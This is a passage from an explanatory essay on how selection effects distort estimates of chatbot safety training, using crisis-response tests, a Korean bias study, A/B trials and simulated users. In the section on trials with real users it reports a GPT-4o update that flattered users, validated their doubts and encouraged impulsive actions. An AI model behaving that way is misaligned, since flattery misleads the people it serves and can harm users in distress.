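The update can still be important with an average effect that small, since one bad response in a crisis can do great harm. A developer might reasonably care more about the effect on people at risk than on everyone. But the selection problem would remain, because the target would then be all at-risk conversations, including those of people who opted out and those that the detector misses. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

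Anthropic's tests show how much a result can depend on the choice of conversations. These are the shares of appropriate responses that Anthropic reported for two models, without claude.ai's standing instructions:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single invented messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| Invented conversations of several turns about suicide and self-harm | 56% | 86% | +30 |
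| Real conversations that users shared, continued partway through | 36% | 91% | +55 |

All three results can be correct. Combining them to estimate the effect in deployment would require knowing how often each situation arises there and whether the test conversations resemble real conversations in the same situation. The largest change comes from the only test with real users, but an older Claude model had already influenced those conversations, sometimes for the worse.

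Classifying conversations by topic alone may not be enough. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over time. When the signs were all in one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. A developer who recorded only the topic would get the wrong average effect if warning signs were spread across conversations differently for evaluation users than for other users.

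The GPT-5.6 system card reports results on difficult prompts separately from forecasts for real traffic. On the difficult prompts, OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as earlier ones, except on gore. In the replay forecast described earlier, the notable changes were in sexual content and mental health instead, but they were small enough that the disagreement may be due to chance. A later claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" also rests on challenging requests, taken from production and from people trying to provoke failures, so it is evidence about requests like those.

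### When training changes which answers count

A safety measure can also change which of a model's responses enter the calculation. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested this with 8,139 questions about social groups. Each asks which of two people did something but gives too little evidence to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". Any other answer either follows a stereotype or goes against it.

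Han had already trained the model to write short Korean responses. The safety training used 2,757 pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows each question before and after the safety training.

| Answer before | Questions | "Unknown" after | Stereotyped after | Counter-stereotyped after | Unreadable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 6,519 | 6,421 | 11 | 0 | 87 |
| Stereotyped | 1,397 | 827 | 517 | 10 | 43 |
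| Counter-stereotyped | 223 | 168 | 7 | 30 | 18 |

The training replaced 827 of the 1,397 stereotyped answers with "unknown" and added only 11 stereotyped answers where the model had said "unknown". Yet bias benchmarks commonly report the stereotyped share of the questions that a model *answers*, and that share rose from 86.2% (1,397 of 1,620) to 93.0% (535 of 575).

The share of stereotyped answers rose because counter-stereotyped answers fell by 82%, from 223 to 40, while stereotyped answers fell by only 62%. Here R=1 means that the model gave an answer, so the training directly affects which cases enter the sample, as in the earlier graph for training that changes who is recorded.

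In Han's counts, both versions of the model answered 564 of the same questions, and the stereotyped share of those answers was 93.4% before the training and 92.9% after it. On the 1,056 questions that only the earlier version answered readably, the share had been 82.4%. The whole rise in the stereotyped share therefore came from which questions dropped out. This doesn't prove that the model's underlying preference stayed the same, because the 564 questions include only those that both versions answered.

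The stereotyped share of *all* questions avoids the problem. It is the product of how often the model answers, A, and the stereotyped share of its answers, L. The change in it splits exactly into two parts:

ΔS = L₀ × ΔA + A₁ × ΔL

Here the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the safety training. S fell from 17.2% to 6.7%. Answering less often lowered S by about 11 points, and the higher share among the remaining answers raised it by about half a point. When Han repeated the safety training with two other random seeds, the results for S differed by about 1.5 points, so the fall is much larger than the variation between runs.

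A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by computing the harm rate only among responses that aren't refusals. If safety training makes the model refuse mildly risky requests but still answer the worst ones, that rate could rise even as users receive far fewer harmful responses. On a fixed set of prompts, the developer can avoid this by dividing the number of harmful responses by the number of prompts. To do the same with feedback data, it would also need to know how many conversations received no feedback.

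Han also found that training can change how well a filter works. Two detectors searched financial advice for required warnings, such as a warning that investors may lose money. The stricter detector confirmed 67.5% of the warnings the looser one found in the original model's responses, 43.8% after the training in short responses, and 98.6% after further training to include the warnings. Neither detector is perfect, and Han could not verify afterwards which model had produced each set of responses. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a filter catches the same share of harmful responses before and after training, and the odds-ratio method for flagged data depends on that assumption.

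### Trials with real users

Randomly assigning real users to models avoids many of these problems, but only if the trial measures the right outcome. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and three days later it started withdrawing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had first run an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

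The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people used the model. OpenAI says the test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions.

OpenAI might well have made the same decision if it had tested the update on a perfectly representative sample. People often like flattery, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-ups than average to Claude conversations with potentially distorting effects. OpenAI had measured how much people liked the responses, so reweighting could at best have estimated how much all users would like them. User ratings had also influenced the update through a new training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The few people who rate responses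 can therefore change the model for everyone.

OpenAI then planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch. This is a sensible way to find problems, since even one volunteer can report a fault that nobody had thought to measure. It is much less useful for estimating how common the fault is, because people who sign up to test chatbots probably use them differently from everyone else.

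*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomize people's access to AI. They focus on how AI changes what people can do, but much of the advice also suits trials of safety training. Under the guidelines, researchers should state which people, tasks, settings and AI system a result is meant to cover, and treat a single study as evidence about that combination only. They should also avoid relying on convenience samples, short artificial tasks and participants who know AI unusually well.

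Protecting volunteers can also distort a trial's results. Suppose a trial in the invented example turned away anyone at risk, to protect them from the worse model. At-risk conversations could then never enter the data, and the trial would find an effect of −0.2 points when the true effect in deployment is −0.78. Following the guidelines' advice to state the target population would at least make this gap visible.

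Volunteers can also leave partway through. If the new model keeps suggesting helplines and this drives away people in crisis, the people remaining in each group will differ even though they were assigned at random. The researchers would have to follow up with everyone they assigned, including those who quit.

The guidelines recommend a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A developer would then need about 16,100 conversations per model instead of 9,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting the −0.432-point effect among opted-in users, and the extra conversations would not reduce the selection error.

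### Simulated users who change with the treatment

If people in crisis won't or shouldn't volunteer, a developer might use a language model to simulate them, and give the same simulated person to the old model and the new one. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may not be the ideal experiment it appears to be.

A developer describes a simulated user in a few words, such as a 30-year-old man, and the simulator infers everything else from the conversation, which includes the treatment. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches, one of whom uses technical language. The simulator may play a serious athlete when talking to the technical coach and a less active man when talking to the other. If the second man is happier with his coach, that may be because he is easier to please.

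With A for the treatment, L for the traits in the description and U for all the others, the simulated experiment measures

E[Y | A=a, L] = Σu E[Y | A=a, u, L] × P(u | A=a, L)

In a real randomized trial, the last factor would be P(u | L), because assigning someone to a coach doesn't change who they were beforehand. In the simulation, this factor can also depend on the treatment a, because the simulator was trained on text in which different sorts of people encounter different treatments. The simulated experiment is therefore confounded in the same way as an observational study.

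This could make safety training look less effective than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new model asks users more often how they are feeling, and the simulator responds by making 20% of them at-risk instead of 10%. With the harm rates from the opt-in example, harm would fall from 1.9% to 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.44%. The apparent effect would be −0.46 percentage points instead of −0.78, only because the new model faced a more vulnerable group.

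To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues use *negative control outcomes*, which the treatment can't affect in real people. They asked simulated users about their race, citizenship and politics, or whether they had already heard of the film under discussion. For each question, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares of each answer. The result is zero, apart from chance variation, when the groups match. In the invented example, it would be 0.1 for the share of at-risk users.

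The check covered six simulators, in an opinion survey and in conversations with an assistant that recommended or criticized a book or film. Most runs showed substantial drift. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted, perhaps because they infer less from context. But one of those two drifted most in the survey, so choosing a weaker simulator doesn't reliably prevent drift.

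Adding details to the description often reduced the drift. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about further traits, drew answers equally from both treatment groups, and gave the same answers to both versions of a user in the next round. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome generally helped, but general facts such as income and education sometimes increased the drift, for the same reason that adjusting for the wrong variable can worsen an ordinary observational study. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure changed little in the conversations with the assistant.

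A developer that tests chatbots on simulated users could easily run this check by asking those users, after each conversation, about events that happened before it. Passing would give only limited reassurance. In the book conversations, some models' answers about demographics barely differed even while the estimated effect was still changing, and the drift showed up only in answers to a more specific question.

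Even with a simulator that never drifted, the developer would have to decide how many of the users who opted out are in distress and how many only hint at it. Those facts make the effect −0.36 instead of −0.78 in the second possible world, and the opted-in data don't contain them.
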